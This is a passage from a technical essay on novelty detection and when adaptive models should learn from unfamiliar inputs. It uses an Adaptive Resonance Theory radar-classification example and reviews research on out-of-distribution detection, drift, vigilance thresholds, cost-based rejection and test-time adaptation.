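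Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The network had never had to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A standard detector, which measures distance from each known class, adjusted for how much the familiar data vary in each direction, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. An ART category covering the cats' features would have accepted many of the dogs with a high match score and a familiarity score near 1.

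A better distance formula might help, so Li and colleagues estimated how much improvement was possible. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do because the unfamiliar images would not exist yet. On difficult sets of images, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. With the largest network they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but they measured it with a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might recover some of it.

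They also found that a detector can fail even when the features contain the difference, because most of the other features obscure it. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an operator would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing which to keep.

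Many detectors use the classifier's confidence instead of distance. But a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image, for instance one that shows objects from two classes, and confident about an unfamiliar image that fits a known class well. Li and colleagues tested 14 models at a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. By the same measure, ARTMAP-FD accepted about 2 percent on the real pulses. The tasks are too different to rank the methods, but the gap suggests that a good result on a dozen navigation radars is weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

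#### New kinds of data and new classes

Training on a narrow type of data can leave a network unable to detect even obvious differences. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for an idealised case. Suppose every training image is a microscope slide of colon tissue. Because all the images are tissue slides, that fact doesn't help separate the classes. A network that keeps only the information it needs for classification will discard it, and will then have no basis for distinguishing a handwritten digit from a slide. The proof assumes that training compresses the data as far as the task allows and that the features marking the domain are independent of those marking the class. Real networks compress less, so Yang and colleagues also tested how far the problem appears in practice.

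With a classifier trained on colon slides, the usual confidence-based detector accepted 38.2 percent of handwritten digits as familiar, and an average of 53.0 percent across all the outside datasets, at a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar slides. A related effect, *neural collapse*, may add to the difficulty. Late in training, the features of all the members of a class tend to shrink to a single point, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites findings that features close to this state make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate from familiar ones.

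To fix this, Yang and colleagues measure distance in the features of a second network, trained on many kinds of images and left unchanged. The table gives averages over ten specialised datasets, including satellite photographs, food and playing cards. Each entry is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted, so lower is better.

| Detector | New classes of the same kind of image | Other kinds of image |
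|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Distance in the classifier's own features | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Distance in the general network's features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| General network first, then the classifier's features | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The general network almost eliminates obvious errors, such as taking a digit for a slide. It does not help with a new class of the same kind of image, where every detector in the table accepts around 60 percent or more. The ship has this second problem, because a forty-first emitter is still a radar, and its pulses have a frequency, a length and an interval, as those of the other forty do. A vigilance gate on learned features might reliably keep out corrupted recordings and engine noise but still absorb the new emitter into an old category.

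### Unfamiliar text

A language model has no fixed list of classes that an input could fall outside. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news articles. The model will summarise the recipe, perhaps badly, and there is no classifier confidence for a detector to use. Researchers have instead used the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to measure how far that text is from a reference collection.

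*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, using unfamiliarity to filter harmful prompts. The filter learned from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. It compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours in the feature spaces of three text-encoding models and flags those that look untypical. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the filter also flagged 2 percent of harmless prompts. Most older detectors flagged over 90 percent of harmless prompts in tests of this kind.

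The filter's performance depended heavily on how the harm was worded. With AdvBench, which contains blunt harmful requests, it flagged 16 percent of harmless prompts. With HarmBench, the better of the filter's two versions flagged 58.5 percent, and with XSTest 81 percent, too many for practical use. A detector of untypical text has little basis for flagging a dangerous request written in ordinary language. The filter may also have done well on tweets partly because it recognised the genre, since the harmless prompts were instructions written for chatbots.

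Superficial differences of this kind can account for most of a good score. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.919 for spam, which fell to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length. Length can make a text unusual in a sense, but a gate that froze on long messages would not be responding to anything the operator cared about.

Saghir also found a case where distance was misleading. He described each text with nine numbers that track how a small language model's internal state changes from layer to layer. A classifier trained on labelled examples used these numbers to detect hateful messages with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from a set of ordinary messages, computed from the same numbers, gave an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful messages tended to look more familiar than ordinary ones. The hateful messages lay to one side of the reference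 set on average, but they were close together, while the ordinary messages were so widely scattered that many were farther from the centre than the hateful ones.

The same distance worked for spam, with an AUROC of 0.742 on messages held back for testing. Equalising the scatter of the two groups raised the AUROC for hateful messages to 0.545 but lowered it for spam to 0.636, so an operator has no simple correction to apply without knowing which case applies. Both examples use a single centre for all familiar texts. ART's many separate boxes might follow a scattered group more closely, but Saghir did not test them, and in a second experiment, on ironic tweets, distance to the ten nearest familiar examples also ranked the groups in the wrong order.

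#### Recognising a name and knowing the facts

Some kinds of unfamiliarity are very easy to detect from a language model's internal activity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. In each group, 42 names were famous, 42 were real but obscure, and 42 were invented. Before a model began its answer, simple measures of how concentrated its internal activity was separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. They separated famous from obscure names equally well, so the models were not just reacting to made-up spellings. The signal was about as good in the smallest model as in the largest.

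The models made almost no use of this signal. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. A separate gate that read the signal could therefore be useful. Asking a model whether it recognises a name is less reliable. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20 percent of invented names.

But a model can register a name as familiar and still get the facts about the person wrong. Under strict marking, which required five correct answers out of five, Brzezinka's smallest model got none of the 42 famous athletes right and the largest got 19. More lenient marking raised these to 6 and 33. Within the famous group, the measures that had detected invented names well were poor at telling correct answers from false ones. A gate set to respond to unfamiliar names would treat all of these athletes as familiar, including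 the ones the model was wrong about. Brzezinka compared very famous names with very obscure ones, so the results don't show how the signal behaves for the many names in between.

### Familiar inputs whose right answer has changed

Suppose a navy buys a common fishing-boat radar and fits it to its missile boats. The ship's receiver picks up the same pulses as before, so they fall inside the old category's box, pass the vigilance test and get a familiarity score of 1. The label "fishing boat" used to be correct for these pulses, but it is now dangerously wrong when they come from a missile boat.

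Researchers distinguish this from an ordinary change in the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in the inputs virtual drift, which a detector can find without knowing the right answers. Real drift is a change in how the right answers depend on the inputs, and finding it typically requires labels. The two often happen together, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a detector without labels can still notice when they do, because part of the change is in the inputs. If the ship's new owners also ran the radar at a slightly different frequency, such a detector might notice the change.

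If the inputs do not change at all, no improvement in the score will help. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the limit as a theorem, building on earlier results about drift. Imagine a detector that receives a batch of inputs and has to say whether they come from before or after a change. It sees only scores that a fixed rule computes from the inputs. Let δ measure how much the distribution of such batches has changed, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if there is no overlap. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the "before" and "after" cases, then satisfies

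best possible accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ)

A fixed rule gives the same score to the same input, so the scores cannot differ more between the two periods than the inputs do. At δ = 0.1, the best possible detector is right 55 percent of the time. At δ = 0, it is right half the time, however large the batch, and a longer stretch of inputs helps only if their pattern over time has changed. ART's match and familiarity scores are both fixed rules as long as the categories stay the same. The limit also holds when the categories learn, because without labels they too depend only on the inputs.

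Sanderink tested the limit with images. Pooling the scores of 10,000 images detected a change in image quality with an AUROC of 0.955. When she changed only the labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is chance level. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise reports that no label-free measure changed at all when only the correct answers changed. Both null results follow from the mathematics, so the experiments illustrate the limit more than they provide evidence for it.

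Her main application is an example with messier data, a model that ranked up to 100 AI-linked American stocks by expected return. In 2021, its rankings over 90 days became slightly worse than chance, with an average correlation of about −0.07 between predicted and actual order, and market volatility did not signal the decline. Pooled uncertainty scores barely distinguished the model's good days from its bad ones (AUROC about 0.55). An index based mainly on how accurate the model's recent rankings had been reached 0.72. All of these results come from simulations on historical data.

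The opposite mistake is to flag a change in the inputs that doesn't change the right answers. A repaired antenna, for example, might alter every pulse the ship receives without changing which radars are friendly. Li and colleagues argue that in many such cases the operator should want the model to handle the change rather than flag it. In one of their examples, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95 percent of the items from a different collection as familiar. They count this as a failure of detection, but that collection uses the same three possible answers, so the model may well have been able to answer correctly. *OODBench* (2026) describes a shift in the field from detecting new categories towards detecting the inputs that a model gets wrong, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

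Someone eventually has to supply the right answers to show which inputs a model gets wrong. A supervised ART network can use those answers. If the crew learns who now owns the fishing-boat radar and corrects the label, match tracking rejects the old category and the network can learn the new answer in a different one. But the correction comes late. Sanderink's index could not use a ranking until 20 trading days had passed and the returns were known. On the ship, the crew might learn the right label only from an intelligence report months later, or from a missile attack.

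## How the threshold is set

The ship example used a vigilance of 0.8 only because that made the arithmetic easy. A real operator needs a value that reflects how much harm a wrong update would do, as the proposal's second premise requires. ART gives little guidance on choosing one. Brito da Silva and colleagues point out that its users don't have to choose the number of clusters but must choose vigilance instead, which is also difficult. Researchers have derived thresholds from a model's errors, from the incoming data and from probability theory. An operator can also set the threshold by starting from the potential harm.

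### Raising vigilance after a mistake

Match tracking uses errors to adjust vigilance. Carpenter, Grossberg and J. H. Reynolds introduced it in 1991 as part of ARTMAP, the forerunner of fuzzy ARTMAP. When an input arrives with its correct label, the network does the following:

1. It sets vigilance to a baseline value and searches as usual until a category passes the vigilance test.
2. It compares that category's label with the correct one. If they agree, the category learns the input.
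3. If they differ, the network raises vigilance to just above the category's match score. The category now fails, and the search continues among categories that match the input better.
4. If no existing category passes with the right label, a new category learns the input and takes that label. Vigilance then returns to the baseline.

Suppose category 1 from the worked example is labelled "fishing boat" and category 2, still a single point at (0.6, 0.4), is labelled "coastal radar". A pulse train labelled "missile boat" arrives at (0.4, 0.4). It lies inside category 1's box, so category 1 ranks first and passes the test with a match score of 0.81. But "fishing boat" is the wrong label, so vigilance rises from 0.80 to just above 0.81. Category 2 passes next, with a score of 0.90, but its label is also wrong, so vigilance rises to just above 0.90. Only the uncommitted category can now pass,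 and it becomes category 3, labelled "missile boat".

Vigilance rises only as far as each error requires, so categories stay broad except where the classes are hard to separate. An engineer can set the baseline to zero and let match tracking raise ρ from there, which makes choosing ρ much easier.

A single correction has little effect, however. If another missile boat's pulse train arrives at (0.42, 0.40), category 1 still ranks first because the input is inside its box, while category 3 has a choice score of only 0.99. The network will again classify it as a fishing boat unless the crew supplies a label, in which case match tracking will reject category 1 and let category 3 absorb the input. The crew would have to supply many such corrections before category 3 covered the missile boats' full range.

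Match tracking also raises vigilance after a wrong answer by a rule that doesn't account for how serious the mistake is. The same rule applies whether the model mistakes a missile boat for a fishing boat or confuses two makes of fishing-boat radar.

Other error-based methods need correct answers too. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes an algorithm in which several small models, called experts, each handle one type of situation. When prediction error jumps, the algorithm searches for a stored situation that resembles the current input. If it finds one, it switches to the expert for that situation and updates it. Otherwise, it freezes the current expert and adds a new one. Checking error as well as similarity is useful because an input that looks familiar can still lead to a badly wrong prediction, but the designer must still choose a threshold for each.

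### Learning the threshold from the data stream

A ship at sea receives many pulses and few labels, so a threshold calculated from unlabelled data would be more practical. *A Parameter-free Adaptive Resonance Theory-based Topological Clustering Algorithm Capable of Continual Learning* (Masuyama, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CAE, an algorithm that calculates its threshold this way. CAE stores small regions of the data as nodes and treats each group of linked nodes as a cluster. Its threshold is the average distance from a node to its nearest neighbour. When an input is farther than this from the closest node, CAE creates a new node.

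CAE has to store some nodes before it can measure the distances between them. It therefore turns the first inputs into nodes without any test, until another node would add almost no variety. It then calculates the threshold, and recalculates it only if later deletions leave too few nodes. So the earliest data largely determine what counts as close, which is a problem if the ship switches on its receiver in an unusual place.

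Masuyama and colleagues compared CAE with its hand-tuned predecessor, CAEA, and other methods on 12 datasets. The table shows average ranks among the nine methods and variants tested, where 1 is best.

| Method | All classes mixed together | Classes arriving one after another |
|---|---|---|
| CAEA, tuned separately for each dataset | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| CAE, no tuning | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| CAEA, one average setting for all datasets | 3.5 | 3.8 |

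When classes arrived one after another, which is closer to what a deployed model faces, CAE did about as well as CAEA with one average setting. The separately tuned version did better in both cases, but its settings were chosen for scoring highest against the correct labels of the test data, so an operator without labels could not find them.

CAE was among the best methods at retaining earlier classes, but it produced too many clusters. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, it formed an average of 36.5 clusters when the species were mixed and 83.3 when they arrived one at a time. Some of these were isolated nodes that the algorithm had not yet deleted. On the ship, each surplus cluster could appear as another unnamed emitter for the crew to investigate.

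IDAT, a later algorithm described in *An Adaptive Resonance Theory-based Topological Clustering Algorithm with a Self-Adjusting Vigilance Parameter* (Masuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2025), keeps recalculating its threshold from a window of recent inputs. It finds each input's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the window, then sets the threshold at a quantile of these similarities. At the 0.25 quantile, for example, a quarter of recent inputs have a nearest neighbour less similar than the threshold. IDAT adjusts the quantile according to how well its nodes are connected. It also lengthens the window while the distances among recent inputs stay consistent and shortens it when they don't.

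IDAT was tested on 24 datasets of 150 to 245,057 samples. When all the data was available in mixed order, it had the best average rank of 12 algorithms on two measures of agreement with the true classes. Some of the other algorithms were not significantly worse, but they needed tuning or advance training. IDAT also formed about as many clusters as there were classes, so it largely avoided CAE's main fault. Masuyama and colleagues report that it also outperformed existing methods in continual learning.

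However, a threshold based on recent data can change with the model's surroundings. In a port full of similar navigation radars, most inputs have a close neighbour, so the threshold would be strict. On the open ocean, with a few dissimilar emitters in range, it could become much looser. IDAT might then absorb a radar into an existing category when it would have treated the same radar as new in port, although the radar is no less dangerous at sea.

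IDAT can also lose or mislabel rare inputs. If too many nodes have learned only one input each, it keeps the most recent and deletes the others, which could include the only record of a hostile radar detected once. New nodes start as inactive, and IDAT normally uses only active nodes to label inputs, so it can learn a new emitter but keep reporting it as an old one until there is enough evidence for the new node.

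#### A threshold between two typical distances

*A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids* (Tasnim and Kehtarnavaz, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The system changes a hearing aid's amplification settings when the wearer moves between environments, such as a street and a restaurant. It starts a new segment of background sound whenever it detects a change, then compares each segment's average with those of stored environments. Here ρ is the largest distance that still counts as a match, so a lower value is stricter.

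The system learns ρ from two kinds of distance. It compares the two halves of each long segment to estimate how much one environment varies, and it compares successive long segments to estimate how much environments differ. It then sets

ρ = ½ (median within-segment distance + median between-segment distance)

Neither distance requires a label. Medians also limit the damage when the system misses a change or detects one that did not happen.

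In one test, the system processed 30 audio streams made from recordings of buses, parks, shopping malls and streets. It ended every stream with four stored environments. Its running labels, issued after a ten-second delay, contained the right number of environments in 24 streams. A fixed ρ tuned on labelled recordings gave the right number in 25. On a second collection, which many people had recorded on their phones, the learned threshold gave the right number in 19 of 30 streams and the tuned one in 15. A threshold learned from the stream can match a tuned one, and may do better when conditions change.

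This success depended on more than ρ. The average of a few seconds of sound is unreliable, so the system allows a larger distance while a segment is short. Without this allowance, the share of streams in the first test for which the system found the right number of environments fell from 80 to 40 percent. Tasnim and Kehtarnavaz also used labelled recordings to choose eight other settings. In three streams from collections they had used during development, the system still split one environment into two, and in two other streams it merged two environments.

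The best threshold depends on whether it is worse to split an environment or to merge two. In a simplified version of the system, loosening ρ from 0.0176 to 0.0216 raised the share of streams with the right number of environments from 33 to 93 percent. But in nearly a third of the streams, the number was right only because an extra environment made up for two that had merged, and agreement with the true environments fell from 0.859 to 0.774, where 1 is perfect.

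Placing ρ halfway between the two medians weights the two errors equally. That may be reasonable in a hearing aid, where merging two environments only gives the wearer a poorly suited setting. Wrong merges are more serious for the ship's operator, who would want a stricter threshold but can't determine how much stricter from the pulses alone.

### Thresholds from a probability model

An alternative is to ask whether an input is more likely to come from a known category or a new one. Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, derived a simple rule of this kind, DP-means, from the Dirichlet process mixture, a model in which the number of categories can grow as data arrive.

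In this model, each existing category has a prior weight equal to n, the number of inputs it already contains. A new category has a fixed prior weight, which represents how readily the model expects something new. The members of a category scatter around its centre with variance σ². For an input at distance r from the centre, the relative probability of that category is

n × exp(−r²/2σ²)

For a new category, the model averages over all the places where the centre could be. Kulis and Jordan make the prior weight for new categories shrink along with σ², in such a way that the relative probability of a new category is approximately

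exp(−λ/2σ²)

Here λ is a positive number chosen by the user. Taking the logarithm of both expressions and multiplying by −2σ² turns the most probable option into the one with the lowest cost:

cost of an existing category = r² − 2σ² ln n

cost of a new category = λ

As σ² approaches zero, the term containing n disappears, and the rule opens a new category if the squared distance to the nearest centre exceeds λ and uses the nearest category otherwise. DP-means repeatedly applies this rule to the whole dataset, moving each centre to the average of its members, until nothing changes. The procedure never increases the sum of squared distances plus λ times the number of categories. Broderick, Kulis and Jordan (2013) later applied the same limit directly to the model's probabilities, so the approach no longer depended on a particular fitting algorithm.

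If the ship applied the rule to each pulse train on arrival, λ = 0.05 would group the original four in the same way as ρ = 0.8, although the two thresholds limit different things. The first three would form a category centred at about (0.31, 0.38). The fourth, at (0.6, 0.4), has a squared distance of 0.083 from that centre, which exceeds λ, so it would open a new category.

| | Vigilance ρ in Fuzzy ART | Penalty λ in DP-means |
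|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Size of the box after stretching to reach the input | Squared distance from the input to the centre |
| Stricter setting | Higher | Lower |
| Scale | 0 to 1 | Any positive number, in squared units of the data |
| Limit on gradual change | The sides of a box add up to at most d(1 − ρ) | None on how far the centre can move, though each input moves a large category less |

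λ is easier to interpret than ρ because it is the price of a new category, in the same units as the misfit from using an old one. But the derivation explains only the form of the rule. The user still has to choose λ.

In the full model, before σ² approaches zero, the threshold rises with the size of the category. A category with n members accepts an input if r² is below λ + 2σ² ln n. With λ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.005, the threshold is about 0.07 for a category with 10 members and 0.12 for one with 1,000, so an input at a squared distance of 0.083 would join the larger category but not the smaller. This is statistically sensible because an odd reading is more likely to come from a common emitter than a rare one. It is less attractive as a safety rule because it makes the most common friendly radar the easiest for an enemy to imitate.

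#### When animals revise an old memory

In *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv use the same type of model to explain how animals learn. They propose that an animal groups its experiences by their hidden, or latent, causes. If a new experience probably has the same cause as earlier ones, the animal revises its existing memory. If a new cause is more likely, it forms a separate memory and leaves the old one intact.

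This could explain why learned fear often returns after it has faded. A rat that receives a shock after a tone learns to freeze when it hears the tone. In extinction training, the experimenter plays the tone repeatedly without a shock until the freezing declines. On the latent-cause account, the sudden absence of shocks is so surprising that the rat infers a new cause. It learns that the tone is now safe but keeps the old memory that the tone means a shock.

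Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. They reasoned that if shocks gradually became rarer, no single trial would be surprising enough to suggest a new cause, and the rats would revise the original memory. One group of rats had ordinary extinction, with no shocks. A second received occasional shocks at growing intervals before the shocks stopped. A third received the same number of shocks at shrinking intervals. Fear later returned in the first and third groups but not in the second, so the occasional shocks alone are unlikely to have prevented its return.

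The experiment supports the idea that large surprises lead to new memories and small ones to revisions. It does not show that rats calculate probabilities as the model does, because a simple threshold on prediction error would make a similar prediction. The surprise also came from the outcomes, since the tone was the same throughout, so an ART network that received only the tone would have found a perfect match in every trial.

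A judgement about causes also does not settle which response is better, because the consequences of revising a memory can differ even when the probabilities are the same. A therapist treating a phobia would want the patient to revise the old memory, but a navy whose enemy gradually changed its radar would usually want to keep the old record alongside the new one.

### Adding costs

C. K. Chow included consequences explicitly in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow considered a recognition system that can either name the most probable class or reject the input, for instance by passing it to a person. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Assuming a correct answer costs nothing, the system should name the class only if

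p ≥ 1 − (cost of rejecting ÷ cost of an error)

If an error carries a loss of 100 and asking a person carries a loss of 3, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 0.97. Chow showed that, given accurate probabilities, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

The reasoning behind Chow's rule, which concerns answers, also applies to learning. In this invented example, p is the chance that an input belongs to a known category. The penalty is 100 for absorbing an input that does not belong, 5 for creating a needless category and 3 for asking a person. The person always decides correctly, and the model learns nothing until then. The expected penalties are 100(1 − p) for absorbing, 5p for creating and 3 for asking.

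| p | Absorb | Create | Ask | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2 | 4.9 | 3 | Absorb |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | Ask |
| 0.40 | 60 | 2 | 3 | Create |

The system should absorb when p is above 0.97, create when it is below 0.6 and ask a person in between. Ordinary ART can only absorb or create, so it needs just one threshold, and the best value would be about 0.95.

#### From a score to a probability

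To use these thresholds, the operator has to convert a score into p, and that conversion depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In Granger and colleagues' experiment with 36 simulated aircraft, ARTMAP-FD accepted 77 percent of familiar aircraft and 24 percent of unfamiliar ones from a single view. The next table combines those rates with three proportions of unfamiliar aircraft and applies the costs above. It leaves out the risk of choosing the wrong known class.

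| Proportion of aircraft that are unfamiliar | p if the network accepts | Cheapest response | p if the network rejects | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.997 | Absorb | 0.968 | Ask |
| 10% | 0.967 | Ask | 0.73 | Ask |
| 50% | 0.76 | Ask | 0.23 | Create |

If only 1 percent of aircraft are unfamiliar, an aircraft that the network rejects is still almost 97 percent likely to be familiar. If half are unfamiliar, creating a new category after the same rejection has the lowest expected loss. A threshold set in quiet home waters may therefore not suit a war zone, even if the detector works equally well in both and each type of error does the same harm.

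To estimate the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, the crew needs some reliable identifications from where the ship is operating. They could identify a random sample of signals by other means and use the results to update the estimate. That would take fewer labels than match tracking, which needs one for every input it checks.

#### Novelty and harm

The example so far assumes that creating a correct new category does no harm. Now suppose that 5 percent of novel sources are hostile and that learning from one causes a loss of 100, perhaps because the enemy has designed its pulses to corrupt the ship's library. At p = 0.4, the chance that a new category is needless still contributes an expected loss of 2. The chance that the source is both novel and hostile is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 percent, which adds another 3. Creating a category now has an expected loss of 5, so asking becomes the best response.

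At p = 0.4, asking has a lower expected loss than creating a category whenever more than about 1.7 percent of novel sources are hostile. Suppose two pulse trains both have p = 0.4, one received near a friendly port, where 0.1 percent of novel sources are hostile, and the other in a contested strait, where 5 percent are. The model should create a category for the first and ask about the second. A rule based only on the match score can't do both if the two trains have the same score.

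Changing vigilance would not help, because it affects only which category learns the pulses. No setting results in a question to the crew.

Separate thresholds for different categories would solve part of the problem. If wrongly absorbing an input carries a loss of 100 for "fishing boat" but only 10 for "unidentified, keep watching", the model should absorb rather than ask when p is above 0.97 for the first category and above 0.7 for the second. The operator could therefore set stricter vigilance for categories that lead the crew to relax.

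The match score does not measure the chance that a novel source is hostile, and no existing category captures it. A single similarity score cannot represent both novelty and harm when the two vary independently. The operator needs a separate estimate of harm, based for example on the ship's location, recent intelligence and which navies are operating nearby.

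## Systems that learn from familiar inputs and systems that learn from surprising ones

The proposal's third premise is that unfamiliarity is a reason to hold back learning. Engineers have built systems on both this idea and its opposite. Some image classifiers update during use only on inputs they classify with confidence, while some memories for language models change most when an input contradicts what they already store.

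### Learning from confident predictions

In test-time adaptation, a deployed network adjusts some of its weights to the inputs it receives, without being given correct answers. Researchers developed it mainly for poor-quality inputs, such as photographs taken through fog or with a failing sensor. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly names 76.1 percent of ordinary photographs but only 18 percent of artificially corrupted ones.

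Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed using the network's own confidence in place of correct answers. A classifier gives every class c a probability p_c, and the entropy of its prediction measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

With four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.39. On corrupted images, low-entropy predictions were more often right, so Wang and colleagues designed a method, Tent, that adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions. Tent classifies a batch of inputs and then changes the parameters that scale and shift signals inside the network, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. The changed network classifies the next batch.

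On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0 percent, against 49.9 percent for a simpler method that only re-estimated the average and spread of the signals. But Tent made a network trained on handwritten digits worse at reading photographed house numbers, raising its error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. Tent strengthens whichever answer the network already favours. If the ship's classifier gives a pulse train a probability of 0.6 for "fishing boat" and 0.4 for "missile boat", learning from that pulse train raises the 0.6, even if the pulse train came from a missile boat.

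Later methods therefore restrict which inputs the network may learn from. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, sorted corrupted images by entropy and adapted a network on different shares of them. Low-entropy images helped most, and adding the highest-entropy ones reduced the benefit. Their method, EATA, gives an input with entropy E the following weight in the update:

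weight = exp(E₀ − E) if E is below the threshold E₀, and 0 otherwise

The rule uses entropy instead of ART's match score, but it has the same form as the proposed gate because the network learns only on one side of a threshold. EATA also skips an input if the network's prediction for it closely resembles the average of earlier predictions, because another such input would add little. So even a method that favors familiar inputs excludes the most familiar ones. A penalty on large changes to important weights protects the network's original abilities.

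A filter for confident predictions does not detect model collapse, a failure in which a network assigns every input to a few classes, because collapse is the easiest way for a network to become confident. SAR, the method presented in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also ignores high-entropy inputs, but it restores the original weights if average entropy falls too low. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) keeps SAR's filter and adds constraints on the network's internal features to make collapse less likely.

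#### How long the gains last

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested these methods on long streams of images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. ETA is EATA without the penalty that protects important weights.

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
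|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA, reset at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, reset when predictions concentrate on few classes | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

Filtering inputs did not prevent collapse on the hard stream, where ETA and EATA did worse than the network that never adapted. With another type of network, a vision transformer, ETA did worse than no adaptation even on the easy stream (45.1 percent against 54.9 percent).

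Resets made a much larger difference. Lim and colleagues' method, in the bottom row, resets the network when its predictions become more concentrated than their running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where the damage begins, and resets more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. In one test, lowering the trigger threshold caused more unnecessary resets but still improved accuracy, so interrupting the network's self-training helped even when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

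*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that online adaptation can still collapse into predicting only a few classes, and its method includes a check for this. In one of the paper's tests, Tent's accuracy ranged from 1.5 percent on foggy images to 69.8 percent on images with altered brightness.

Adaptation also takes time. Sreeram and colleagues tested 11 methods under time limits, in more than 750 evaluations, and found that none was clearly best. In one set of 240 evaluations, the method that was usually best without a time limit was outperformed in 211. If adapting makes a receiver miss half of its incoming data, it must double its accuracy on the rest to get as many inputs right as it would without adapting.

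#### Unlabelled radar pulses

Granger, Rubin and colleagues (2000) tested something very close to the proposed gate, using ART itself on radar data. In *Classification of incomplete data using the fuzzy ARTMAP neural network*, they trained a network on about 130 labelled pulses from 15 types of radar, described by carrier frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. It classified 91.4 percent of new pulses correctly. Training on about 26,000 labelled pulses raised this to 99.6 percent, so the network trained on the smaller set still had much room to improve.

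The researchers then let the network learn from further unlabeled pulses, but only those that were familiar and clearly fit one category. They raised vigilance, to 0.7 in one set of tests, and lowered the learning rate. The network ignored any pulse that failed the vigilance test, whereas ordinary ART would have opened a new category for it. It also ignored a pulse if the winning category's choice score was less than 0.05 above the runner-up's, since the pulse might belong to either.

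With suitable settings, these precautions greatly reduced the damage from unlabelled pulses, but Granger and colleagues never saw the network do significantly better than one that ignored all unlabelled data. The geometry of Fuzzy ART suggests why. A pulse inside the winning box changes nothing, and a pulse outside it stretches the box based only on the network's own prediction.

The result comes from one data set, and unlabelled inputs may be more useful elsewhere. Grossberg mentions self-supervised ART, a model that Amis and Carpenter published in 2009, which trains first on some labelled data so that it can later learn effectively without labels. The 2000 study is still discouraging for the ship, because a gate that admits only familiar pulses may protect the library without improving it.

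### Learning from surprise

Researchers at Google built a memory on the opposite principle. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a small additional neural network whose weights change while the model reads. For every token (a word or part of one), the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory M has to learn to produce v when it receives k. Its error is

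error = |M(k) − v|²

The gradient of this error, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes with the memory's weights, serves as the measure of surprise. After each token, the memory changes as follows:

change = η × previous change − θ × gradient

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

Here θ sets how much the current surprise counts, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how quickly old content fades. The model computes all three from the input.

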